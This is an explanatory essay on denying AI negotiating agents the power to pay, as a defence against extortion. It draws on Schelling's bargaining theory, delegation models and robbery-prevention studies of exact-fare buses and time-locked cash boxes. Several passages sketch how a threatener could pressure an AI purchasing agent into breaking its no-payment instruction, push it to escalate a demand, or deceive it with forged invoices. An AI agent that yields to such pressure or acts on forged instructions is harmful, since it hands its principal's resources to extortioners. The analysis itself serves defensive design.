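# AI negotiators without the power to pay or concede

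## What it means to separate the negotiator from the money

An organisation can separate the negotiator from the money by giving whoever talks to outsiders no power to pay them. The negotiator may be an employee, a lawyer or an AI agent (a program built on a language model that reads messages and acts on them), while another person, another program or a fixed rule controls the money. Organisations do this for several reasons, including to protect against fraud and to deter threats, since threatening a negotiator who cannot pay looks like wasted effort.

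Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to request quotes for packaging, negotiate delivery dates and draft orders. An unknown sender tells the agent that unless the company transfers $100,000 by Friday, hundreds of accounts will post that its products poison children. The agent has no access to any bank account, so it cannot send the money, however persuasive the sender is. This may not help the company, because somebody there can still send the money and the sender may not know what the agent can access.

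In this example the purchasing agent is the *negotiator*, the component or person that communicates with outsiders. The *resource holder*, perhaps a finance director, is the component, rule or person with the power to pay or to grant what the sender demands. Both act for a *principal*, here the company. The sender is the *threatener*, a party that announces harm unless someone meets a demand. A *concession* is anything of value that the principal's side gives up under pressure, such as cash, a discount, a refund or a binding promise. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market, where the concession would be leaving the market.

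*Separation* means that the negotiator has no power over the resources demanded, so a negotiator can be separated from one resource but not another. A purchasing agent without a bank account may still be able to sign a ruinous three-year supply contract, and a threatener who finds this out will demand the contract instead of money.

### Four strengths of "cannot"

"The agent cannot pay" may describe at least four arrangements, and a threatener would have to do something different to get round each.

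The weakest form of separation is an instruction. The agent has the company's card, but its instructions forbid using the card to pay off threats. Only the agent's compliance prevents payment, so a single message can get the threatener paid if it pressures the agent into breaking the rule or convinces it that the rule has an exception for emergencies.

In a somewhat stronger arrangement, the agent can't make a payment itself but can draft one for a manager to approve. Passing a request to something with more authority is called *escalation*. The threatener then only has to convince the agent that it should ask, not that paying is right. Most companies would want the agent to ask, because management ought to hear about a plan to accuse the firm of poisoning children. But reporting the threat also delivers the demand to someone who can approve the payment.

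A stronger separation gives the agent no payment tool and no way to request a payment, though another component or person could pay at any moment. Arguing with the agent then achieves nothing, but the threatener can still look up the finance director's address and write to her. This is *redirection*, which means moving the pressure from the negotiator to the resource holder or to another target. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A rule at Yale denied instructors the power to change a course grade once they had recorded it. A student gained nothing by pressuring the instructor, though presumably someone at the university could still amend the record.

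The strongest arrangement leaves no one able to pay in time. A time lock on a bank vault stops the manager as well as the cashier from opening it, so a robber gains nothing by threatening someone more senior. How much protection this gives depends on who sets the deadline. A robber standing in the bank cannot wait long, but someone threatening a smear campaign can easily postpone it by a week.

The four arrangements are hard to tell apart from outside. "I am not able to make payments" is literally true if the agent has no payment tool, but only loosely true if it has instructions not to pay. An agent with full access to the accounts can also send this message if its owner tells it to.

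### When a threat pays

Whether a threat is worth making depends on a short calculation. Let R be the payment demanded and k the cost of making the threat, which includes preparing the material and running the risk of arrest. Let c be the further cost of carrying the threat out after a refusal, and p the probability, as the threatener sees it, that the target concedes. With probability p the threatener collects R. With probability 1 − p they face a refusal and spend c. They spend k in either case. On average the threat pays when

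pR − (1 − p)c − k > 0,

which rearranges to

p > (c + k) / (R + c).

The middle term expresses a point from the lecture notes *Credible commitments* that someone who makes a threat loses something if it fails, while someone who makes a promise loses something if it succeeds. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) uses an expected payoff of the same form for a state considering an attack, which gains if nobody retaliates and loses if somebody does.

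With illustrative values of R = 100, c = 10 and k = 5, in thousands of dollars, the threshold is 15/110, or about 13.6%. A threatener who puts the chance of payment at 20% expects to gain $7,000, and one who puts it at 10% expects to lose $4,000. Separation therefore only has to bring the threatener's estimate of p below the threshold, not make payment impossible.

The threshold can vary widely with the cost of carrying out the threat. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on extortion, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys all $10,000 of his money at a cost of $500 to herself. If making the threat is free, the formula puts her threshold at one third. If pressing the button cost her $5,000 instead, she would need to be more than 83% confident that Bob will pay. A companion essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, gives Bob a button that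 destroys $2,000 of Alice's money. If he is certain to press it in reply, her cost rises from $500 to $2,500 and her threshold to about 71%. Retaliation and policing work by raising the threshold, whereas separation lowers p, the probability that Bob pays, without changing the threshold.

That makes the separation a weak defense against threats that take little effort to make. If software writes the messages, so that k falls to 0.1, and the sender never means to carry out the threat, so that c is zero, the threshold is only 0.1%. The threatener will then write to almost anyone, because even a slight doubt that the agent lacks access is reason enough to try.

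Separation also does nothing when the threatener profits from the harm itself. A rival firm might gain more from the smear campaign than the campaign costs, which makes c negative. If that net gain exceeds k, the inequality holds even at p = 0, so the rival would run the campaign even if no one could pay.

The formula assumes that the threatener punishes every refusal, which is open to doubt. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a 1959 lecture that RAND later reprinted, Daniel Ellsberg observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener or is irrational. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, find that a threatener who cannot commit in advance and would lose by carrying out the threat cannot extract any money. On that reasoning, the manufacturer could ignore the message. But people do carry out threats that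 no longer benefit them. Reinhard Selten's model of kidnapping, which *Kidnapping Model* (2017) extends, includes some positive probability that the kidnapper kills the hostage over too low an offer, although the killing does not improve his position. Ellsberg also describes ways threateners can make themselves believed, such as binding themselves irrevocably or appearing irrational. A company that has to plan is therefore safer assuming that some refusals bring the harm.

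### Deterring a threat and refusing one

Schelling wrote that protection against extortion "depends on refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate". He added that the target has to show obstinacy before the threatener makes the threat and commits to it. Once the threatener is committed, being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good.

Before sending the message, the threatener has spent nothing and can pick another target, so they have no reason to write if they already know that the purchasing agent cannot pay and that nobody else will. This deterrence depends on *commitment*, which means that the company has given up an option in advance so that others expect it not to use that option. Once the message has arrived, the threatener has spent k and may have staked a reputation on following through. An agent that only then explains that it has no access to the money is refusing,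 which does not prevent the campaign and triggers it if the threatener has already committed.

Separation costs the company money whenever deterrence fails. Suppose refusing the demand for 100 always triggers the smear campaign, which would cost the manufacturer 300. A company that has made payment impossible loses 300 per threat, while one that always pays loses 100. Separation therefore leaves the company better off only if it cuts the number of threats by more than two thirds.

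That calculation understates the cost of paying. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages others to try, so a concession can cost far more than the amount handed over. If each payment of 100 draws later demands that bring the full cost to 250, the separation needs to prevent only a little over one sixth of threats to be worth having. The result depends heavily on this full cost, which few companies could estimate. It still shows that a separation no threatener knows about is a poor defence against extortion, because it removes the option of paying without deterring anyone.

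### Extortion, hard bargaining and deception

*Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion by comparing outcomes with a default, which is what would have happened if the threatener had left the victim alone. Surrender must be the threatener's best outcome and must leave the victim worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than either dropping it or never having made it, and must also leave the victim worse off than the default. This last condition separates extortion from *hard bargaining*. A supplier who says "pay my price or I sell to someone else" is also making a threat, but if the supplier walks away, the manufacturer is back where it started, whereas a smear campaign would leave it worse off.

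People dispute what counts as the default. When managers propose a pay cut in a declining industry, the union treats existing pay as the default, while the managers treat a profitable company as the default. The same essay describes a photographer who sells compromising pictures back to the couple in them. This looks like plain blackmail unless the couple merely wandered into a shot of someone else.

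American courts have settled some of these disputes by asking who has a right to what. In *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (2014), heard by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, small businesses accused the review site Yelp of manipulating reviews to make them buy advertising. One of them, a dentist, alleged that nine five-star reviews vanished within days of her declining to advertise and that her rating fell from five stars to three. Yelp denied tampering with reviews. The judges held that the claim failed even if the manipulation had occurred. A plaintiff alleging economic extortion had to show either that the law already protected them from the harm or that the defendant was not entitled to charge for what it was selling. The dentist had no right to have good reviews appear on Yelp, and Yelp was entitled to sell advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Businesses accusing Yelp of extortion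 lose another round in court* (2014) quotes the ruling's description of the pressure as "at most, hard bargaining". Someone who treats a page with those reviews as the default could reasonably call the same conduct extortion. The sender of the poison message is an easier case because they have no service to sell.

*Deception* works by changing beliefs and needs no threat. Schelling's example is a buyer who lies about his income. Schelling contrasts him with a buyer who insists that he will not go above sixteen, although the seller knows that his *reservation price*, the worst price he would accept, is twenty. The second buyer is bargaining hard but has misstated no fact about himself. Against an AI agent, deception might be a forged invoice or a message falsely attributed to the finance director. A threat can also be deceptive, as when the person threatening the smear campaign has no accounts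 ready to post anything.

Separating the negotiator from the money works differently against deception, hard bargaining and extortion. An agent with no payment tool cannot pay a forged invoice, even if the forgery completely convinces it and whether or not the forger knew the tool was missing. In hard bargaining, a limit may win a better price if the other side can see it, but may only cause the deal to collapse if it is hidden. Separation can deter extortion only if the threatener knows about it beforehand. Much of the evidence on AI agents comes from tests of haggling and trickery, and holding firm in those tests does not show that a system would deter a blackmailer.

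How well a separation protects against threats depends on whether the threatener can see it and whether the pressure moves to whoever holds the resources. *Observability* is the degree to which a threatener can check that the separation is real. Suppose a threatener expects a 40% chance of payment from a company with no separation and no chance from one with complete separation. At the illustrative threshold of 13.6%, they will leave the company alone only if they are at least 66% sure that the separation exists. Pressure can also move to the finance director, who controls the money. If half of all threats reach her and she pays half of those, p is 25%, and the threat is worth making even though the purchasing agent cannot spend anything.

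## Schelling's buyer with fixed instructions, and the economics of delegation

Economists use the word *delegation* when a principal sends someone else to bargain or compete on its behalf. In 1956, Schelling used the purchase of a house to explain how delegation could win the principal a better price. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who says he will pay only $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him, because a buyer who walked away at $18,000 would give up a gain of $2,000.

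Schelling's answer is to make it impossible for the buyer to pay more. He makes the buyer an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to spend $16,000 "but not a cent more". The agent cannot exceed his authority, and the directors cannot constitutionally meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has to choose between $16,000 and no sale, so he will sell if he would rather have $16,000 than keep the house.

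The example works only if the instructions are fixed, since an agent who may make exceptions will hear many reasons to make one. The board must also stay out of reach for longer than the seller is willing to wait. The seller must know about both the instructions and the board; if he doesn't, Schelling calls the device "a needless surrender of flexibility." Finally, the seller must not have committed himself first. If he has already bound himself to take no less than $19,000, neither man can move and the sale falls through, although both might have gained from a price in between. Schelling points out that this can happen by accident if the two bargain by letter and each signs a binding offer before the other's arrives.

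Schelling found similar arrangements in politics and labour disputes. When American officials negotiate under a law that Congress will not reconvene to change, foreign governments can see that their position is firm. Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that accepting anything much below $2 would prove the leaders incompetent, so they would lose their posts if they accepted less. In an example closer to extortion, one country threatens a purely punitive tariff on some other product during trade talks about cheese and cars. If the other country's representatives have instructions that don't allow them even to consider other products, the first country has to save the threat for another occasion.

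A limit on one term of a deal can leave other terms open. Schelling observes that a party committed to a wage figure has a way out if the talks turn to fringe benefits that nobody can convert into wages. The house seller might accept $16,000 for the building and ask $3,000 for the curtains. This works if the buyer has separate authority to buy furnishings.

### Going over the buyer's head

Schelling raised an objection to a similar device. Suppose the buyer has no board and instead makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller again seems unable to get more than $16,000.

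But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum, say $500, to release the buyer from the bet, and add that otherwise he will sell the house for $16,000. The third party would get nothing from that sale and so does better to take the $500. The buyer can then afford $18,000 again, and ordinary haggling resumes. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments merely "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". They help the buyer only if the third party is harder to reach than the buyer or has less reason to give in.

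The directors may be easier to persuade than the holder of the bet, because they want the house and lose something if the sale fails. Likewise, the smear campaign in the poison example would damage the finance director's own company. Giving her control of the money therefore leaves the decision to someone with a strong reason to pay.

Schelling distinguishes between costs that only transfer money and costs that use it up. The $5,000 forfeit would pass from the buyer to the third party, so the three of them together lose nothing by cancelling the bet. A long journey to find the third party costs money that none of them gets back, so the commitment is real to that extent. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation becomes too expensive. A company could get a similar effect by requiring signatures from several people who are hard to assemble.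 He also imagines institutions whose business is holding such contracts and would be ruined if they ever renegotiated one.

### Adding doubt and redirection to the calculation

The earlier calculation of when a threat is profitable can include both redirection and doubt about the separation. Using the same illustrative figures, the threatener demands $100,000, spends $5,000 on making the threat and $10,000 on carrying it out, and needs a better than 13.6% chance of payment.

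Let q be the threatener's confidence that the separation is real, and s the chance that a target without one would concede. If a real separation rules out payment altogether, the overall chance of payment is (1 − q)s, and the threatener stays away when

(1 − q)s < (c + k) / (R + c).

In the earlier example, an unseparated target would concede 40% of the time, and q had to exceed 66%. If the target would concede half the time, q has to exceed about 73%, and if it would always concede, q has to exceed 86%. A company known for paying therefore needs more convincing proof of separation than one known for refusing, and it may find that proof harder to supply because outsiders have seen it pay.

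Redirection needs a different sum. Let h be the chance that the resource holder concedes once the threat reaches her, and r the extra cost of reaching her. The threatener expects to gain

hR − (1 − h)c − k − r.

With h at one half, this comes to 50 − 5 − 5 − r, or 40 − r. Separation then deters the threat only if r, the cost of reaching the finance director, is more than $40,000. Finding her email address costs almost nothing, and if the purchasing agent forwards the message to her, r is zero. Hiding her address is unlikely to raise r to anywhere near $40,000.

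Making her less likely to concede would do more. If h falls from 50% to 20%, redirection is worth only 7 before the cost of reaching her, and below 13.6% it is worth nothing even when reaching her is free. A company could lower h with a firm policy against paying, if threateners believe it.

If the director is easy to reach and likely to pay, proof that the agent cannot access the money may even help the threatener, who learns not to waste time on the agent.

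### Contracts the other side can see

Later economists put Schelling's reasoning into formal models, mostly about firms competing or bargaining rather than extortion. *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff, 1998) summarises one of the best known, a 1987 model by Fershtman and Judd. In this model, firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each owner pays a manager according to both profits and sales. A manager who earns something on every sale produces more than the owner would. A rival who sees the contract expects this and cuts back, because high output from both firms would push the price down too far.

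In an invented example, two firms make the same product at $40 a unit, and the market price is $100 minus the total number of units. If the owners run the firms themselves, each makes 20 units, the price is $60 and each firm earns $400. Now one owner visibly hires a manager whose pay leads him to make 30 units. The rival does best by making 15, so the firm with the manager earns $450 and the rival earns $225. If both owners hire such managers, each firm makes 24 units at a price of $52 and earns $288. Each owner had a reason to delegate, but both would have earned more if neither had.

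In extortion, the threatener can delegate too. Schelling describes handing a threat to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the further costs. If the target has made payment impossible and the threatener has made punishment automatic, and each learns of the other's commitment too late, the harm follows even though neither side wanted it.

Delegation does not have to leave both sides worse off. Segendorff also reports a 1991 result by Fershtman and colleagues, in which two principals hire agents to bargain for them. If the principals have a broad enough choice of contracts, they can make any cooperative outcome the only one the agents would reach. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* considers a simpler contract, in which a seller sets a minimum price for her intermediary and pays a commission on anything above it. The seller gains substantially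 from the minimum when the contract has commitment value. When it has none, her best contract is linear, with the intermediary's pay rising at a constant rate with the price.

### Secret instructions

A board could announce a limit of $16,000 and privately tell its buyer to go to $19,000 if he must. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can commit anyone if the other side cannot see it. His main result, as stated in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002), is that with unobservable contracts, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same whether or not the parties delegate. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own.

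Roughly, the seller sets a price according to what he expects the agent to accept, and a secret instruction cannot change that expectation. The board takes the seller's price as given, so it does best with an agent who would accept whatever the board itself would accept. The seller can work this out, so he treats the agent as he would treat the board. Announcing a strict limit changes nothing, because a board that had set no limit would announce one too.

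Katz allowed for an important exception, which is that principals also write contracts to motivate their agents or share risk with them, and these clauses can commit an agent as a side effect. A purchasing manager who loses part of her bonus for every dollar over budget will resist a higher price even if nobody designed the bonus with suppliers in mind. Payment controls may work similarly. Companies deny purchasing staff access to the bank account to prevent fraud, and a threatener who knows this is common practice has some reason to expect it without seeing a particular company's rules.

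Koçkesen and Ok found another way hidden contracts can matter. In their example, a proposer can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and the responder $5. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

The responder may hire an agent on one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the agent only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, and the weak contract pays for accepting either. The proposer sees that he faces an agent but cannot see the contract. A low offer earns him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer earns him $1 in both cases. He therefore makes the low offer if he thinks the contract has more than a one in five chance of being weak.

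This leaves two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the proposer expects a weak contract, so hiring an agent would gain the responder nothing and he plays in person. In the second, the proposer expects a tough contract, so the responder hires an agent and receives the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider the first kind implausible. A responder who hired an agent on a weak contract would get $1 minus the cost of the agent, which is less than he would get by playing in person. Anyone who has paid for an agent has therefore presumably chosen the tough contract. They prove a more general version of this argument for games in which the players move in turn and see each other's moves, provided that agents are cheap enough, the other side can see whether there is an agent, and nobody renegotiates the contract once the game has begun.

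The argument works only if hiring an agent would otherwise waste money. A manufacturer that uses an AI agent to save staff time would do so whether or not the agent could access the bank account, so a threatener who encounters an AI agent cannot infer whether it has that access.

*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) also counts against it. In this experiment, people played a simple ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. When responders used an agent whose instructions the proposers could not see, the responders' share fell, because proposers thought the agents were more willing to accept tough offers. Proposers who used their own agent did better, although the agent did not commit them to anything. The experiment involved offers of money, not threats, but if threateners react the same way, an unfamiliar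 agent could make them think they are more likely to be paid.

### When the other side can almost see the commitment

It is more common for outsiders to have some evidence about a commitment, which they may misread, than for a contract to be completely open or secret. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second mover sees the first mover's choice with even a tiny amount of error.

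To see the reasoning behind this finding, suppose the manufacturer decides whether to cut off its agent's access to the money. Doing so slows purchasing, which costs the company 2. When threatened, a company whose agent is cut off refuses and suffers harm of 300, while a company whose agent has access always pays 100. Before making a threat, the threatener investigates and correctly learns whether the agent has access 99% of the time.

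If everyone is certain that the company separates, a threatener who sees signs of payment access will attribute them to the 1% error rate and stay away. The company can then restore the access, save the 2 and still receive no threats. The threatener can foresee this, so it can't be certain that the company separates. If neither side can randomize, the only stable outcome is that the company never separates, the threatener always writes and the company always pays.

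Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that the result holds only if randomising is ruled out. Games like Bagwell's always have another equilibrium, in which the players randomise, and its outcome is close to the one under perfect observation when the errors are small. In the manufacturer's case, the company fails to separate about once in 630 times. The threatener leaves a company alone if it looks separated, and makes a threat about 2% of the time when it sees signs of access. Those signs are right in 13.6% of cases, which is exactly where a threat breaks even, and the small risk of being targeted is enough to make separation worth its cost. The company loses about 2.06 on average, compared with 2 under perfect observation. Few companies would choose their payment controls at random, but a threatener looking at hundreds of companies would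 face much the same odds if a few had neglected theirs.

*The Fragility of Commitment* finds that a small cost of looking can undermine commitment as much as a small error in what is seen. If the second mover has to pay to see what the first mover did, the payoffs in many standard games are the same as if nobody could look. A threatener who is already sure that the company has separated has no reason to pay for an investigation, and so would never notice if the company changed its mind. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value in models where players are less than perfectly rational.

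People in the laboratory behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens would suggest. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, each with a signal of different quality, and the results for experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction. Small errors therefore probably do not make a separation ineffective in practice. A threatener who is only 60% sure of the separation is a more serious problem, because the earlier illustration required 73%.

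### Going back for new instructions

Koçkesen and Ok assume that the principal and the agent do not change their contract once bargaining begins. That assumption fails in Schelling's visit to the third party, a case Green (1992) analyzed formally in *Commitments with Third Parties*. In Green's model, a principal signs a visible and irrevocable contract with an agent, and then the principal, the agent and the opponent can all talk freely. Green shows that the principal can never do better this way than by bargaining alone. To gain from using an agent, the principal must either cut off further communication with the agent, as happens with Schelling's absent board, or prevent the agent from communicating with the opponent.

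The only contracts that could help the principal are ones under which someone's payoff does not rise steadily with their share of the bargain, as when Schelling's buyer forfeits $5,000 for crossing a price limit. Green shows that the opponent can exploit such a contract by offering the agent a second one on top of it, leaving the principal worse off than if they had never hired the agent.

Renegotiation weakens the commitment gained by delegating less if it takes time. Bester and Sákovics (2001), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, model a seller who can face a buyer in person or send an intermediary. The intermediary can break off the talks to renegotiate its contract with the seller. Because this interruption takes time, part of the commitment survives, and the seller gains from delegating whenever the players are patient enough. The gain is smaller in markets where search is more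 efficient.

This suggests that a company facing threats is better protected by requiring approval from a committee that meets every fortnight than from one person who answers emails within the hour. But in the model, delay makes bargaining less attractive, whereas a blackmailer may lose nothing by setting a deadline after the next meeting. In that case, the delay protects the company only if the threat weakens before the committee meets.

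### How much authority the negotiator has

The models so far mostly concern the agent's pay or instructions, while Segendorff looks at what agents may do when talks fail. In Segendorff's model, two countries each divide their resources between something that benefits only their own citizens, such as health care, and something that benefits both countries, such as cutting carbon emissions. Each country's principal sends a citizen to negotiate and can choose someone whose preferences differ from her own. Without negotiation, both countries spend too little on the shared good because neither counts the benefit to the other.

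If talks between low-authority agents break down, the principals decide what their countries will spend. Each principal could have represented herself, so neither ends up worse off than she would be without negotiations, and Segendorff shows that both end up better off. At least one still does worse than if both had negotiated in person.

High-authority agents decide the spending themselves if talks break down. A principal therefore always has a reason to appoint someone who cares less about the shared good than she does. Such an agent would cut emissions very little if the talks failed, which frightens the other side into promising larger cuts. But both principals reason this way, so the agreement produces less of the shared good than one they negotiated themselves. Both can end up worse off than with no negotiations at all.

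Authority here means control over what happens after talks break down, so the result does not directly cover an agent that lacks the power to pay. It is more relevant to a company considering whether to let its agent retaliate on its own, for example by cancelling a supplier's contracts. The company might win better terms with such an agent if nobody else had one. If its suppliers gave their agents the same power, failed talks would do more harm to everyone.

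Agents may also cause more talks to fail. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) observe in *Bargaining through agents* that people bargaining face to face in laboratories nearly always do so efficiently, while bargaining outside the laboratory often breaks down. They attribute the difference to the use of agents. In their experiment, bargaining was substantially less efficient when agents conducted it instead of principals, meaning that the parties missed more of the available gains. Schelling had noted that agents can also favor agreement, since employees whose rewards depend on reaching one may care little about its terms.

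The experiment was about ordinary bargaining, but a company that restricts an agent to deter threats should count this cost too, because the agent will deal with far more suppliers than blackmailers. Suppose the restriction also stops the agent from improving an offer, and the company makes 500 purchases a year, each worth $5,000 to it. If an extra 5% of them fail, the company loses $125,000 a year, which is more than the $100,000 demanded in the poison threat.

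## Time locks, exact-fare buses and bank kidnappings

Long before AI agents existed, bus companies, banks and shops kept money where their staff could not get at it, usually behind a lock that the employee facing the robber could not open. Schelling noticed that some trucks carried signs reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control", and he thought the time lock on a bank vault served much the same purpose. A robber who reads the sign before making a threat learns that frightening the driver will not open the truck.

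Schelling also gave the examples of numbered traffic tickets and the mandatory secret ballot. Police officers could not erase the tickets, so an officer who wrote down the license number before speaking to the driver could no longer give in to the driver's threats. Under a mandatory secret ballot, a voter cannot prove how he voted, so threatening him over his vote achieves little.

Robbery is closer to extortion than the bargaining experiments described so far are. Police also record robberies, so researchers can count them before and after a time lock is installed.

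### Exact fares on buses

In May 1968 a robber shot a bus driver in Washington, D.C., and eight days later someone murdered another driver there. In response, Washington stopped having its drivers carry change, and many other cities did the same over the following year. Under an exact-fare system, passengers put the right amount into a safe on the bus. The driver gives no change and cannot open the safe, so he cannot hand the fares to a robber.

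New York's buses also switched to exact fares in August 1969. *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime* (Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson, 1974) reports that the city's buses had almost no robberies in early 1968, as many as 67 a month just before the change, and seven or fewer in every month after it. It also cites a Stanford Research Institute study of 15 cities, in which monthly bus robberies fell by an average of 98% after exact fares came in.

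Some of that fall might have happened anyway. Cities tend to act when robberies are at their worst, and the institute's "before" period was only a month long in some cities. Bus robbery in New York was also a recent trend that could have passed by itself. But neither explanation easily accounts for a 98% drop across 15 cities.

### Whether the robbers moved to the subway

New York's bus robbers could still rob subway clerks, who held cash in token booths. Criminologists call it *displacement* when crime moves to another place, time or target instead of stopping. Displacement is a form of redirection, although here the robbers would threaten a different set of employees rather than whoever could open the bus safe.

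Subway robberies had been rising by 46% a year before exact fares and rose by 92% a year afterwards. A transit patrolman told The New York Times that the people who used to rob buses and taxis were now robbing change booths.

Chaiken and colleagues found a more complicated pattern over a longer period. Subway robberies had grown by about 56% a year since 1965. They fell below that trend when bus robberies rose sharply in 1968, then returned to it, without going much above it, after buses began requiring exact fares. The trend was almost the same when fitted only to the years before 1968. Some robbers had therefore probably moved from the subway to the buses in 1968 and gone back when robbing buses no longer brought in money.

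On this reading, exact fares sent robbers to the subway, but only about as many as the buses had drawn away from it. If all of the roughly 60 bus robberies a month had been added to the subway's, the increase should have been easy to see, because the subway had only about 139 robberies a month in early 1970. This reading depends on the 56% trend, which Chaiken and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain.

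Some of the robbers are also unaccounted for. When bus robbery was common, buses and subways together had more robberies than the trend predicted, so some of the bus robbers had not come from the subway. Taxi robberies rose in the three months after the change, but Chaiken and colleagues considered this marginal evidence at best that bus robbers had switched to taxis. They thought some of the missing crime had probably moved to targets nobody had identified. They also warned that robberies may at first fall by more than a new measure warrants, because word spreads that the odds have changed, and that some of the crime later returns in another form.

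Displacement harms whoever is robbed instead, so it matters little to the organisation that installs the lock. Chaiken and colleagues cite the argument that an administrator in charge of buses, taxis and subways together might never have agreed to exact fares on the buses. The manufacturer in the poison example would be in the bus company's position, because a blackmailer who can see that its purchasing agent cannot pay may write to a competitor instead.

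### Time-locked cash boxes in betting shops

In the Australian state of Victoria, a public agency ran more than 400 betting outlets, most of them shops with a few selling counters. Clarke and McGrath (1990), in *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops*, describe three changes the agency made. In late 1980 it gave staff cash boxes with time locks. In late 1981 it limited the cash in each drawer to A$500, a limit it later adjusted for each shop. In late 1987 it fitted time locks to the main safes. Notices at the entrances advertised the measures, which covered every outlet except those in very low-risk country areas.

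Clarke and McGrath compared police records for the betting shops with those for other businesses. The last column shows the average amount stolen from a betting shop as a percentage of the 1979 figure, because the agency kept the actual amounts secret. The column for all commercial premises includes only robberies with a firearm.

| Year | Betting shop robberies | Bank robberies | All commercial premises | Average amount stolen from betting shops |
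|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 40 | 35 | 303 | 100 |
| 1980 | 47 | 44 | 343 | 45 |
| 1981 | 20 | 40 | 273 | 25 |
| 1982 | 16 | 60 | 304 | 28 |
| 1983 | 11 | 104 | 400 | 23 |
| 1984 | 14 | 96 | 295 | 93 |
| 1985 | 16 | 86 | 324 | 39 |
| 1986 | 10 | 81 | 400 | 18 |
| 1987 | 28 | 129 | 437 | 119 |
| 1988 | 14 | 61 | 262 | 91 |

Betting shop robberies fell by more than half in the first full year with the cash boxes and kept falling until 1983, while bank robberies more than doubled. The number of shops barely changed over the decade, so closures do not explain the fall. The amounts stolen are weaker evidence, because the average had already dropped by more than half in 1980 and the boxes arrived only late that year.

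Displacement complicates the comparison with banks, because a robber who switched from betting shops to banks would lower one total and raise the other, making the locks look more effective than they were. Australian robbers told interviewers that they would choose other premises if targets became tougher, but an earlier study by Clarke found no sign of displacement between banks and other businesses in Victoria. Betting shop robberies fell by 36 a year between 1980 and 1983 and bank robberies rose by 60, so displacement could explain at most part of the rise in bank robberies.

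In 1987 betting shop robberies almost tripled, and the average amount stolen passed its 1979 level. Robbery rose elsewhere that year too, but this doesn't explain why each robbery yielded so much more. Robbers may have started going for the main safes, which had no time locks until the end of the year. Clarke and McGrath do not test this. If it is right, the locked boxes had led robbers to demand other money in the same shops, which the same employees could still reach.

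The effect of the time locks on the main safes is harder to judge. Betting shop robberies halved in 1988, but so did bank robberies, and the average amount stolen stayed high. In the first half of 1989 there was only one betting shop robbery, which netted A$5. Clarke and McGrath suggest that news of the new safes took time to reach criminals.

The cash boxes seem to have paid for themselves. They cost A$360,000 for about 400 premises. Clarke and McGrath estimate that without them, robbers would have taken A$771,209 between 1981 and 1986. Robbers actually took A$157,064, so the estimated saving, after the cost of the boxes, is just over A$250,000. The estimate assumes that betting shop robberies would have followed the trend at other premises. It leaves out inconvenience to staff and customers, and any benefit from fewer employees facing a gun.

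The drawer limit reduced how much a robber could get, whereas the locks made him less likely to get it. With the illustrative figures used earlier, cutting the amount from 100 to 10 raises the chance of success he needs for the robbery to be worthwhile from 13.6% to 75%. Clarke and McGrath cite interviews in which most robbers said a convenience store was not worth the risk for less than $100. An AI agent with a budget of a few hundred dollars would have similar protection, even if someone threatening it could talk it into spending the whole budget.

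### What a warning sign adds

A time lock deters only robbers who know about it beforehand, so security advice still recommends a sign. Campus Safety's *10 Steps to Safe Cash Management* suggests the wording "Time Lock Safe, Employee Can Not Open", and a second sign saying that little cash is kept on hand.

The evidence that signs work is poor. A 1988 study by Hunter, cited by Clarke and McGrath, found that Florida convenience stores were no less likely to be robbed if they had signs stating that the store used a drop safe or time-release safe and that the clerk could reach only limited funds. Stores in dangerous areas may have been more likely to put up signs, which would hide any benefit. Robbers may also have wanted only the cash in the register, or not have believed the signs, since a store can put one up without buying the safe. The betting shops introduced notices and locks together,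 so the effect of the notices there can't be separated from that of the locks.

Exact fares were much easier to check. Anyone who boarded with the wrong change learned that the driver had no change to give. Every bus in the city followed the same rule, so a robber had no reason to try several buses to find a driver with cash. This may be one reason exact fares reduced robberies much more clearly than the Florida signs did.

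Criminals can also believe for a while in protection that isn't there. In April 1965 New York put extra police on the subway between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Chaiken and colleagues found that serious crime also fell during the day, when there were no extra officers, and that this "phantom effect" lasted about eight months. They attribute it partly to potential offenders' confusion about when the police were on duty. A false sign might deter robbers for a similar period, until enough of them had tested it.

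A sign that fails to prevent a robbery may still protect the clerk. A robber who believes she cannot open the safe has less reason to hurt her for refusing, and may take what is in the register and leave. Stores without time locks can also undermine this benefit by putting up the same sign, because robbers will then stop believing clerks who are telling the truth.

### Locks that open later

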